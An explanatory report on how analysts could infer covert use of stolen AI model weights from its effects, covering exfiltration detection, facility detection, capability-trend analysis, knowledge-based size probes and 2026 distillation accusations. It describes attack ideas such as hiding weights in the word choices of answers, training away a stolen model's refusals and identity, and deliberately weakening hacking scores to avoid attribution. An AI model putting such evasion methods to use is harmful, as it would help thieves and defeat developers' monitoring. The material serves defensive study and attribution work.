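# Inferring covert use of stolen AI weights from its effects

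## What would analysts look for, and why look at effects?

A large AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's answers are good enough, and what the model can do depends on their final values. Companies that sell access to such a model usually keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send in questions and receive answers. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model on their own machines without an account or a bill, and the developer would not see what they asked it.

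Covert use of a stolen model means secretly running it or a modified version of it. No case has been publicly confirmed involving a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time. If it did happen, outsiders might have to infer it from consequences such as a rival laboratory improving faster than its resources explain, a product behaving like someone else's, or cyberattacks and propaganda well above the usual standard of the group behind them. These are downstream indicators, which come from the use of the model, unlike traces of the theft or signs of the building where the copy runs.

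### What a thief gets and what is still missing

The research organisation RAND (2024) explained why thieves would want weights in an early report on how to secure them. Training had cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost, on RAND's estimate, under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. According to RAND, the thief would need only two other things, computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (how the numbers fit together), which the thief might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. The report also noted that the weights of at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irretrievably. Weights from Meta and the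 French company Mistral had appeared openly online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that company's leak.

Those prices are old. In July 2026, a user of Hugging Face, a site where people share models, described getting Kimi K3 to run, which gives a better idea of the present scale. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets anyone download the weights. It has 2.8 trillion weights and is close to the frontier on many tests. Moonshot AI's information page for the model, *Kimi K3*, lists its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, as 93.5%, against 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

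The files came to 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The user needed sixteen Nvidia H200 chips in two servers, free software and two fixes to the official settings. The model was ready about 13 minutes after a cold start. It produced about 147 tokens a second in total across 54 simultaneous requests, or nearly 13 million tokens (more than nine million words) a day. That is enough for a hacking team or a propaganda office to do a great deal, but too little to run a chatbot with millions of users.

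A thief would have a harder time than this user, who had a published recipe and software that already supported the model. For a closed model, the thief's engineers would have to write the serving software or steal it too. That would take a few skilled people, but not a laboratory capable of training the model. The weights also don't come with the know-how for making the next model. According to a later RAND report on protecting that know-how, it is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

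Holding the weights is also different from gaining access to a model that somebody else hosts. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a handful of people in a private Discord group who reportedly reached the restricted model by guessing its location. Although the headline calls this a leak, the group reportedly had access to the model rather than a copy of it. A company can shut off access and check its provider logs, which record who used its hosted model and how, but those logs don't record use of a stolen copy running elsewhere.

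### Three places to look

An investigator could look for evidence of the theft on the developer's network, for the site where the stolen copy runs, or for the effects of the copy's use.

Terabytes of weights are hard to move across a network unnoticed. But an attacker who controls a server might hide the weights, bit by bit, in the word choices of ordinary answers to customers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed a check against this. The developer reruns a random sample of answers on a trusted machine, using the same random numbers, and looks for words that differ. For a one-terabyte model with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, they estimated that an attacker avoiding detection would need more than 200 days to extract the weights, instead of about one.

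*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) then tested the earlier rule as a simple alarm. The rule missed the easier of two attacks and raised a false alarm on every innocent stream of answers. The paper's own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. It caught the easier attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, with no false alarms. When the attacker knew the random numbers and leaked slowly, some leaks went undetected through all 250 answers of the test. Weights could also be stolen by other routes, such as uploading them from a developer's laptop or taking the hardware, which Rinberg and colleagues assume nobody does.

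The site can be very small, since Kimi K3 ran on sixteen chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can find most facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips (the H200's predecessor), because such a facility draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. But a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units like those on a large share of American commercial buildings. Millions of ordinary business customers each use a similar amount of electricity. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

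*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists spies, accidental leaks and whistleblowers among the ways to find secret facilities, but a small operation employs few people who could talk. A state could also run the stolen model in a publicly known data centre, and satellite images don't show which model a chip is running.

That leaves analysts with the effects of using the weights. A cyberattack or propaganda campaign has to affect people outside the thief's facilities, and those people can examine it without getting inside. But every such effect has other possible causes.

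### One invented theft

Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer at an American AI company, and the engineer copies an unreleased model from a backup onto a drive. The company's monitors check the answers sent to customers and detect nothing unusual. The theft has had no observable effects yet, and nobody is looking for any because the company suspects nothing.

The service installs the copy on a few servers in the basement of an office it already owns. Someone might notice the purchase of the chips, but the hosting itself has no effect on anybody outside. The service's engineers then train the model further until it stops refusing to help with attacks, and they make it give a different name when a user asks what it is. They now have a derived model, one made by altering another model's weights. The extra training may weaken or remove the model's fingerprint, a pattern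 in its behaviour or weights that helps to identify it and its descendants.

In the autumn, several offices start using the model. Hackers use it to search for flaws in a foreign electricity company's software and write code to exploit them. A propaganda unit uses it to write comments in Portuguese for a few hundred fake accounts. Intelligence officers use it to summarise thousands of intercepted phone calls a day, and no outsider sees the summaries.

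Effects appear only at this stage. An intruder moves through the electricity company's machines much faster than this group has managed before. Readers in Brazil see fluent, varied comments where they used to see clumsy ones. If the service also lends the copy to a national AI laboratory, the laboratory may make faster progress, and its next product may behave in some of the same distinctive ways as the stolen model.

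Somebody then has to notice these effects and keep the evidence, which victims often do not do. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three outside organisations said they had not previously detected the activity. Those cases involved no stolen weights, but victims of a stolen model could miss its activity too. If the electricity company misses the intrusion, or its system overwrites the logs after thirty days, analysts have nothing to examine. Comments disappear when a platform deletes the fake accounts, unless the platform keeps copies. Any evidence that survives is also divided among organisations. The electricity company has its logs, the platform has the comments, and only the AI company has the original model for comparison.

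Recognition is probably the least reliable step. An analyst would have to conclude that an AI did the work, then that it was this particular model, and then that the user had a stolen copy. Skilled people might have written the exploit, and an open-weight model might have been good enough to write the comments. The laboratory might have trained its product on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a US government advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, covers this practice. The invented case is easier than most in one respect, because the model was unreleased. If the analyst could show that it had been used, the user could not have been an ordinary paying customer.

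### The purpose of the theft decides what shows

A thief with other aims would leave different signs, or none that outsiders could see. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, lists the possible motives. It includes no cases and doesn't estimate how common each motive would be, but it is still a useful checklist.

Offering the stolen model to the public would be the easiest use to detect. The developer could pose as a customer to get query access, meaning it could ask the suspect model questions of its choice and read the answers. Banerjee suggests planting a mark in advance by training the model to respond in a special way to a secret passphrase. The developer could later type the passphrase into the suspect product. According to the post, a developer could easily recognise its model this way, but that seems optimistic if the thief has altered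 the model a good deal.

The thief has little reason to sell to the public. A state such as Russia, Banerjee's example, lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI on price. If the stolen model was unreleased, its developer could also release it and win the customers back. Activists might post the weights online on principle, which would make the theft public. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to do that, because revealing what they had stolen would hurt them diplomatically.

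It makes more sense for a state to strip out the safeguards and put the model to harmful use. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. Cyberattacks and influence campaigns fit the same motive, and they matter more to an outside analyst because they leave evidence behind. After a cyberattack, investigators may have malicious code and a record of commands. After an influence campaign, they will usually have only the text of posts and articles that seem to come from a model they cannot query. Surveillance and much weapons research happen inside the thief's own institutions, so outsiders might never get anything to examine.

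Banerjee sees decent value in stealing a model that its developer has not yet released, if the model speeds up AI research. He imagines one that makes research five times faster, which could let a lagging country overtake the leaders. The weights would reveal few of the methods behind the model, so most of the gain would come from using it. Outsiders might see only that a rival was getting faster. They would also have no public version of the stolen model to compare with the rival's products.

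A thief could also sell copies to other governments. Banerjee suggests a price above $100 million but doubts there would be a market, since open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind. A sale would make an analyst's job much harder, because the effects would appear in the operations of a country that had not stolen the weights. The list also includes a model that copies itself to machines its developer does not monitor, in which case there would be no thief to find.

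These motives make covert use harder to infer from its effects, because a public product would give by far the best evidence and a careful state has the least reason to release one.

### What a sign is worth

Each of these signs can have an innocent cause, so an analyst needs a way to say how much weight each one deserves. The terms for this come from statistics, and an example with water pipes can explain them.

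A water company serves 1,000 houses, and 10 of them have a leaking pipe under the garden. An inspector carries a listening device past every house. It beeps at 9 of the 10 houses with a leak, and at 99 of the 990 houses without one because of garden pumps and passing lorries.

The base rate is the share of all houses that have a leak, which is 10 in 1,000. The false positive rate is the share of sound houses at which the device beeps, which is 99 out of 990, or one in ten. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a beep is at a leaking house than at a sound one. The device beeps at nine in ten leaking houses and one in ten sound ones, so the ratio is 9. Still, only 9 of the 108 houses where the device beeps have a leak, or one in twelve. The same result can be worked out in odds. Before the test, the odds of a leak are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the likelihood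 ratio of 9 gives the odds after a beep, which are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.

Now suppose that the inspector visits only 100 houses with wet lawns, and that half have a leak. The same device beeps at 45 of the 50 houses with a leak and at 5 of the 50 without one, so nine in ten of its beeps are now correct.

Researchers can measure the false positive rate of some tests by trying them on AI models whose origin they know, but they cannot measure the base rate of covert use because there are no confirmed cases. So the same match between a suspect product and a developer's model could justify very different conclusions, depending on what else the analyst knows. For example, good evidence of a break-in at that developer would make theft a more likely explanation for the match.

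## Does a rival's sudden gain in capability point to stolen weights?

A laboratory that stole a better model and released it under its own name would appear to improve faster than before, but so would one that bought more chips or found a better way to train. To use a sudden gain as evidence of theft, an analyst has to show that the gain was unusual for that laboratory and that legitimate causes don't explain it just as well.

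### Measuring a jump

A single test is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models soon get nearly everything right and researchers move on to harder tests. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from school examinations, where pupils may have sat different papers. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, choosing the values that best predict all the observed scores. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple form of the method, in which a model of ability θ has a 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)) chance of solving a task of difficulty δ, or one half when the two are equal. Epoch AI sets its scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 a score of 150.

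For example, Epoch AI scores Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) at 145.6, Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) at 148.2 and Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) at 151.6. The best-fitting straight line through those scores rises by 1.1 points a month and reaches 154.6 on 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gives K3 a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That score is less than a month ahead of Moonshot's trend, and because the interval includes 154.6, K3 may be exactly on it.

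*On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the model's unofficial score right on the existing Chinese trend. Readers of that week's news would have expected a much higher score. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), for example, described a release that had jolted Silicon Valley. The surprise arose partly because K3 did very well on particular tests and partly because people had expected too little.

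Suppose Moonshot had released a copy of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, in July 2026. Fable 5 scores 160, according to scaling01, which would have put Moonshot 5.4 points above its trend line, or nearly five months ahead. Copying a model can raise a rival only to that model's level, so the closer the rival already is, the smaller the jump. An analyst would have to distinguish a gain of about five months at most from the normal variation among models built without theft.

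That scatter is probably large. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Suppose that models built without stolen weights fall around their makers' trend lines in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is a guess. One such model in 44 would then land at least five points above its trend line. Epoch AI lists nine Chinese models from the three months to late April 2026, a rate of 36 a year. With 36 releases, the chance that at least one lands that high is 56%, even if no weights were stolen. An analyst who picks out the most startling release each year would therefore find a "suspicious" jump more often than not. The same jump is stronger evidence of theft if the analyst already had a reason to watch that laboratory.

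A rival's apparent rate of improvement also depends on which earlier model is the starting point. In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, DeepSeek's V3.1 (August 2025) scored 138.5 and its V3.2 (December) scored 144.6. A gain of six points in a little over three months is well above the usual pace, which scaling01 puts at roughly 14 points a year for both OpenAI and Moonshot. But an updated version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, had already scored 141.8 in May. Measured from that model, V3.2 gained less than three points in six months, which is slower than the usual pace.

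### How far behind are the rivals?

Estimates of the gap between countries vary by about as much as the jump an analyst would be looking for. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. It also puts the gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so points do not convert neatly into months.

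CAISI found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covered a Chinese open-weight model released in June. GLM-5.2 was close to the six-month-old GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Anthropic's four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

Kimi K3 came a month later, and scaling01 got three different estimates of how far behind it was. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Comparing the two countries' fitted trend lines on Epoch AI's index gave 6.1 months. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) had reported a gap of only 2.7% in April, which can't be compared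 with these estimates because it isn't a length of time. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightened export controls and cracked down on distillation.

A gap can also appear to close because the leader withholds its best models. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until 7 April, and then gave access only to selected organisations. In scaling01's view, much of K3's apparent catch-up came from American companies holding back their best models. If so, the same K3 would have looked less impressive had Anthropic and OpenAI released all their models.

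### Honest jumps and their causes

Mythos Preview was itself a large jump. scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figure for it into a score of 161 on Epoch AI's index, up from 155.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. That gain of nearly six points compares with about three at the rate scaling01 fitted to Anthropic's other models, 18 points a year. The model's biggest lead in CAISI's tests was at hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and the next best model in CAISI's comparison 41%. Theft is not a plausible explanation for the jump, since no rival was known to have a better model for Anthropic to steal. One model like this also changes the trend, as including Mythos Preview raised scaling01's fitted rate for Anthropic from 18 to 25 points a year.

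A follower's sudden gain is harder to judge, because a follower has somebody to steal from. But the gain may come from a bigger model, since bigger models usually do better. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has almost twice as many weights as DeepSeek V4. The gain may also come from better methods. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot stated that K3's design makes about 2.5 times better use of extra scale than Kimi K2's did. If that is right, Moonshot could have made a large advance without a comparable increase in chips.

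A laboratory can gain capability more quickly by building on a published model. Any laboratory can take K3's weights, for example, and continue training them. A laboratory whose last model scored 148 might then release one that scores 155 within weeks, which would look like six months of unexplained progress on a chart. Using public weights without disclosing it is not theft, but an observer could not distinguish it from theft by the capability score alone.

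Scores can also rise without much change in ability if a developer trains on the test questions or reports only the tests on which its model does well. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier. CAISI estimated eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% against 79% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% against 60%. It is unclear from CAISI's figures whether DeepSeek trained on public questions or picked favourable tests, but either would make a gain in capability look larger than it was.

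Leaked test questions can't explain all of K3's gains. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it on office work with thousands of files that nobody outside the company had seen. K3 scored 1543 on the company's rating scale, 727 points above Kimi K2.6 and just below Fable 5's 1574, so the improvement was real at least for this kind of work.

The US government offered an explanation for K3. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using both Nvidia chips and Fable. Park's *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) describes the allegation that the chips were in servers that Moonshot reached from Thailand. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge of distillation, in a statement summarised in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers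 Reporter’s Question*. Both alleged causes are improper, but neither requires a copy of the weights, so an analyst who had ruled out every honest explanation for K3 still could not conclude that weights had been stolen.

### A copy should match across the board

An analyst can learn more from scores by comparing the whole pattern of strengths and weaknesses. An unaltered copy should do about as well as the original on every test, including tests its new owner has never seen. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows which tests would help. The scores are percentages.

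| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles, public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (writing attacks, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

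From the science and mathematics rows alone, GLM-5.2 could be mistaken for any of the American models, but the other three rows rule that out. A match on one hard test isn't enough to identify a model either. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which different companies built, are within each other's margin of error on PortBench but more than 16 points apart on ExploitBench.

K3's capabilities are uneven, which counts against its being a plain copy of the best American models. It beat Fable 5 at front-end web coding in tests by the evaluation company Arena. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it far behind at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Those models also gained full control of the target software in an average of 20 of 41 ExploitBench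 tasks, while K3 never did. Refusals don't explain the difference, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

This is weaker evidence against other kinds of theft. Moonshot could have stolen an older or smaller model and trained it heavily on web design. Further training could also damage some of the original's abilities while improving others. A thief who knew that analysts were comparing hacking scores could deliberately make the model worse at hacking, but would lose one of the main reasons for stealing it.

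### When does missing evidence count?

DeepSeek's R1, another Chinese model, caused similar alarm before K3 did. It was released in January 2025, and that April the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) considered whether the company had stolen intellectual property. The assessment concluded that there was no way to determine whether DeepSeek had stolen weights, but that theft was unlikely because secondary indicators were lacking.

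Missing evidence counts much against a theft only if the theft would probably have produced it. Suppose a sign appears after 80% of thefts and in 10% of innocent cases. An analyst who looks for it will find nothing in 20% of thefts and 90% of innocent cases, so finding nothing cuts the odds of theft by a factor of 4.5. If the sign instead appears after only 5% of thefts and in 1% of innocent cases, the analyst will find nothing in 95% of thefts and 99% of innocent cases, so finding nothing hardly changes the odds.

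The Virginia argument looks much more like the second case. According to the same assessment, probably only the victim would notice a theft of weights. If so, outsiders would usually see nothing whether or not DeepSeek had stolen anything, and the absence of visible signs is poor evidence of innocence. The assessment lists power consumption, materials and staffing as secondary clues, but only for catching a company that uses banned chips. A company that stole weights could skip the training, so the sign of theft would instead be a laboratory that uses too little electricity or has too few engineers to have trained the model it released.

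The same document gives a better reason for doubt. DeepSeek said that it had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a type made to comply with American export rules. The university could not confirm this, but it calculated that DeepSeek's methods could have reached the reported efficiency on those chips. If DeepSeek could have built the model without theft, the model is weaker evidence of theft. The university's check was only a calculation, though, and repeating DeepSeek's claimed 45-fold speed-up on real hardware would have been slow and expensive.

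DeepSeek published R1's weights, so American laboratories could compare them with their own. If every likely victim had done this and found no match, that would be much stronger evidence against theft than a lack of rumours. Outsiders would still depend on those companies to report the result, and a company that found a match might tell only the government.

### Is the model too big for its maker?

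A laboratory can hide how it trained a model more easily than it can hide the facts the model has learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses those facts to estimate how many weights a closed model has. A model can't work out the year a small museum opened the way it can work out a sum, so it has to store the year in its weights. Storing a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, or nine yes-or-no choices. Earlier research suggests that a model can hold two to four bits of fact per weight, so a billion such years would need between 2.25 and 4.5 billion weights.

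Nobody can count all the facts in a model, so Li sampled them with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some ask when a university was founded or a bridge was built. Others ask for the field of a little-known computer scientist, and the model must also name a real paper, system, employer or co-author to get the point. Li tried the questions on 93 open-weight models whose sizes were public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Every tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points to the share of correct answers. An analyst can use this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

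Li's method gives only a rough estimate of a model's size. To test it, Li left out each model of known size in turn and estimated its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of models and within a factor of three for 86%. For a new model, the 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. A model that refuses many questions will look smaller than it is, so Li treats the figures for heavily safeguarded models as lower bounds. A product that looked up answers on the web without disclosing it would look larger than it is.

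A test of obscure facts has one advantage over an ordinary capability score. Better training methods have let small models solve problems that once needed big ones, but Li found no such trend for knowledge of obscure facts. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer ones knew no more for their size than older ones, within measurement error. A new training method is therefore less likely to explain a surprisingly large amount of knowledge than to explain a surprisingly high mathematics score.

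The next step is to ask whether the maker could have trained a model that large, but a model's total size doesn't determine how much computation its training took. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic operations in training by multiplying six by the number of weights the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training text. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. K3, for example, has 896 blocks of weights known as experts and effectively uses 16 of them at a time.

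Suppose the probes suggest that the model has three trillion weights, and that its training text was 20 trillion tokens long. If the model uses all its weights for every token, training took about 3.6 × 10^26 operations, not far below Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4. If it uses only 50 billion weights per token, training took 6 × 10^24 operations, which is about what Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. The probes can't distinguish these budgets well, even though they differ by a factor of 60, because a model's knowledge is more closely related to its total number of weights than to the number in use.

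The maker's computing power is also uncertain. If Moonshot did have access to servers in Thailand, counting only its known chips in China would have underestimated its computing power. A model that seems too big for its maker may therefore have been trained on smuggled or rented chips, which is probably a more common explanation than stolen weights.

An analyst would also have to rule out open-weight models such as K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. With an interval extending a factor of three either way, the size estimate would have to exceed 8.4 trillion to exclude a model of K3's size. Mythos Preview might be large enough, since scaling01 mentions a rumour that it has 10 trillion weights. But Li's largest model of known size had 1.6 trillion, so an estimate of 10 trillion would require extrapolating Li's line to about six times the size of any model Li had checked.

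A size estimate is a better sign of stolen weights than a score mostly when an organisation with little hardware offers a closed model far larger than any public one. Even then, an analyst who can ask the product 1,400 questions about museums and computer scientists would do better to ask questions meant to identify the model directly.

All these methods need a model that outsiders can test. If a thief gives the copy only to its own hackers or intelligence officers, outsiders have no scores to plot. If a laboratory used the copy only to speed up its own research, its trend line might slowly become steeper, but so would the trend line of an honest laboratory with good AI tools of its own.

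## Can distillation be told apart from stolen weights?

An analyst who suspects that a rival is using stolen weights will usually have to rule out distillation first. In distillation, one model, the student, is trained on the answers of another, the teacher. The student can improve quickly and come to resemble the teacher, much as a product built on stolen weights would. But the student's developer only needs to be able to query the teacher.

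### How distillation works

Suppose a laboratory's model is mediocre at repairing software. Its engineers collect 100,000 faulty programs and pay for a better model, the teacher, to fix them. They run the repaired programs, throw away the ones that still fail, and continue training their own model, the student, on the rest. The student gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts its weights so that the token the teacher chose becomes more probable. If the student gave that token a probability q, the penalty is −ln q, which is 2.3 when q is 10% and 0.1 when q is 90%. Training reduces the average penalty over millions of tokens.

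A company that distils its own model has an advantage over a customer of a commercial service, because it can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible token and train the student to match them all. The customer normally sees little more than the chosen words.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, describes several other ways to use a teacher. A developer can have it write out its reasoning, clean up training data or grade the student's own attempts. A student that learns only from grades never trains on the teacher's text, so it could gain ability without picking up the teacher's phrasing.

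Much distillation is legitimate. OpenAI offers its customers tools for it, and the image-model company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium model into smaller ones. So before examining a particular product, an analyst should consider distillation a much more likely cause of a resemblance than stolen weights.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, according to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

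The White House took up the charge on 23 April in a memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to the heads of federal agencies. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models using proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Anthropic also accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. That campaign would be larger than MiniMax's, which involved 13 million exchanges.

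In their joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six companies' development strategy: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They alleged that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3.

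It is hard to say how much all this helped. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. A third of that total is 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to teach its R1 model from worked solutions, though CNAS makes the same comparison and calls the difference orders of magnitude. The three companies also did not take equal shares. If their exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek's came to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's set, and MiniMax's came to at least 120 billion. So, based on the traffic that Anthropic detected, distillation from Claude could explain a large gain at MiniMax much more easily than one at DeepSeek.

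Chinese officials rejected the accusations. The embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry also called the claims groundless, but its spokesperson defended distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

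When Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable 5 to make K3, one Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). But Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 is dated 9 June, which leaves about five weeks. That is probably too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, though it might be long enough for a final round of training on Fable's answers. AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

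### What the accusers had seen

Anthropic made its case from provider logs and account data. It matched IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their services. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic saw nearly half of MiniMax's traffic switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

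None of this required examining a finished Chinese model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

The government's public case is harder to assess. Chow reports that Kratsios presented no evidence in July that Fable's answers had gone into K3. The September advisory is more detailed, but press accounts of it mostly describe traffic: false accounts, premium subscriptions shared by whole teams, and resellers that hide where requests come from. The agencies may also have unpublished intelligence.

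Someone running a stolen copy needs no accounts with the provider and leaves no records in its logs, so American companies' success in catching distillers doesn't indicate how often they would catch a thief.

The logs could still help indirectly. If a product closely resembles Claude and Anthropic can find no trace of its maker among its customers, distillation becomes a somewhat less likely explanation. But no developer has complete logs. CNAS points out that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share it with the model's developer. Distillers also hide among ordinary customers, and Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A laboratory can also train on the answers of a model that somebody else distilled from Claude, in which case Anthropic's logs would contain nothing from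 that laboratory.

### Resemblances that don't settle the matter

Distillation and stolen weights both raise a model's overall ability, so a high score can't distinguish them. Scores show little even about distillation. In an example from CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of programming, than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. That could be because programming skill is easier to extract from a teacher model's answers, or because Chinese companies use their limited computing power for skills they can sell.

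A familiar style is also weak evidence of stolen weights. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied its style so well that human raters thought them competitive with ChatGPT, but automatic tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training examples barely covered. An analyst should therefore expect cheap distillation to yield a product that sounds like Claude without matching its abilities, while a thief has a reason to train the familiar style away to hide the theft.

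Models sometimes claim to be a rival's model. *"Wydestylowali Fable 5". Biały Dom oskarża Chińczyków o kradzież technologii Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Polish computer magazine PC Format, reports that Kimi K3 introduced itself as Claude. A student can learn to do this from training answers that contain the teacher's name, or from the many chatbot conversations people post on the web. A model with stolen weights might not do it, because a careful thief would change the name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Kun Li and colleagues, 2024) found this confusion about identity in about a quarter of 27 models and attributed it to models making things up, not to copying.

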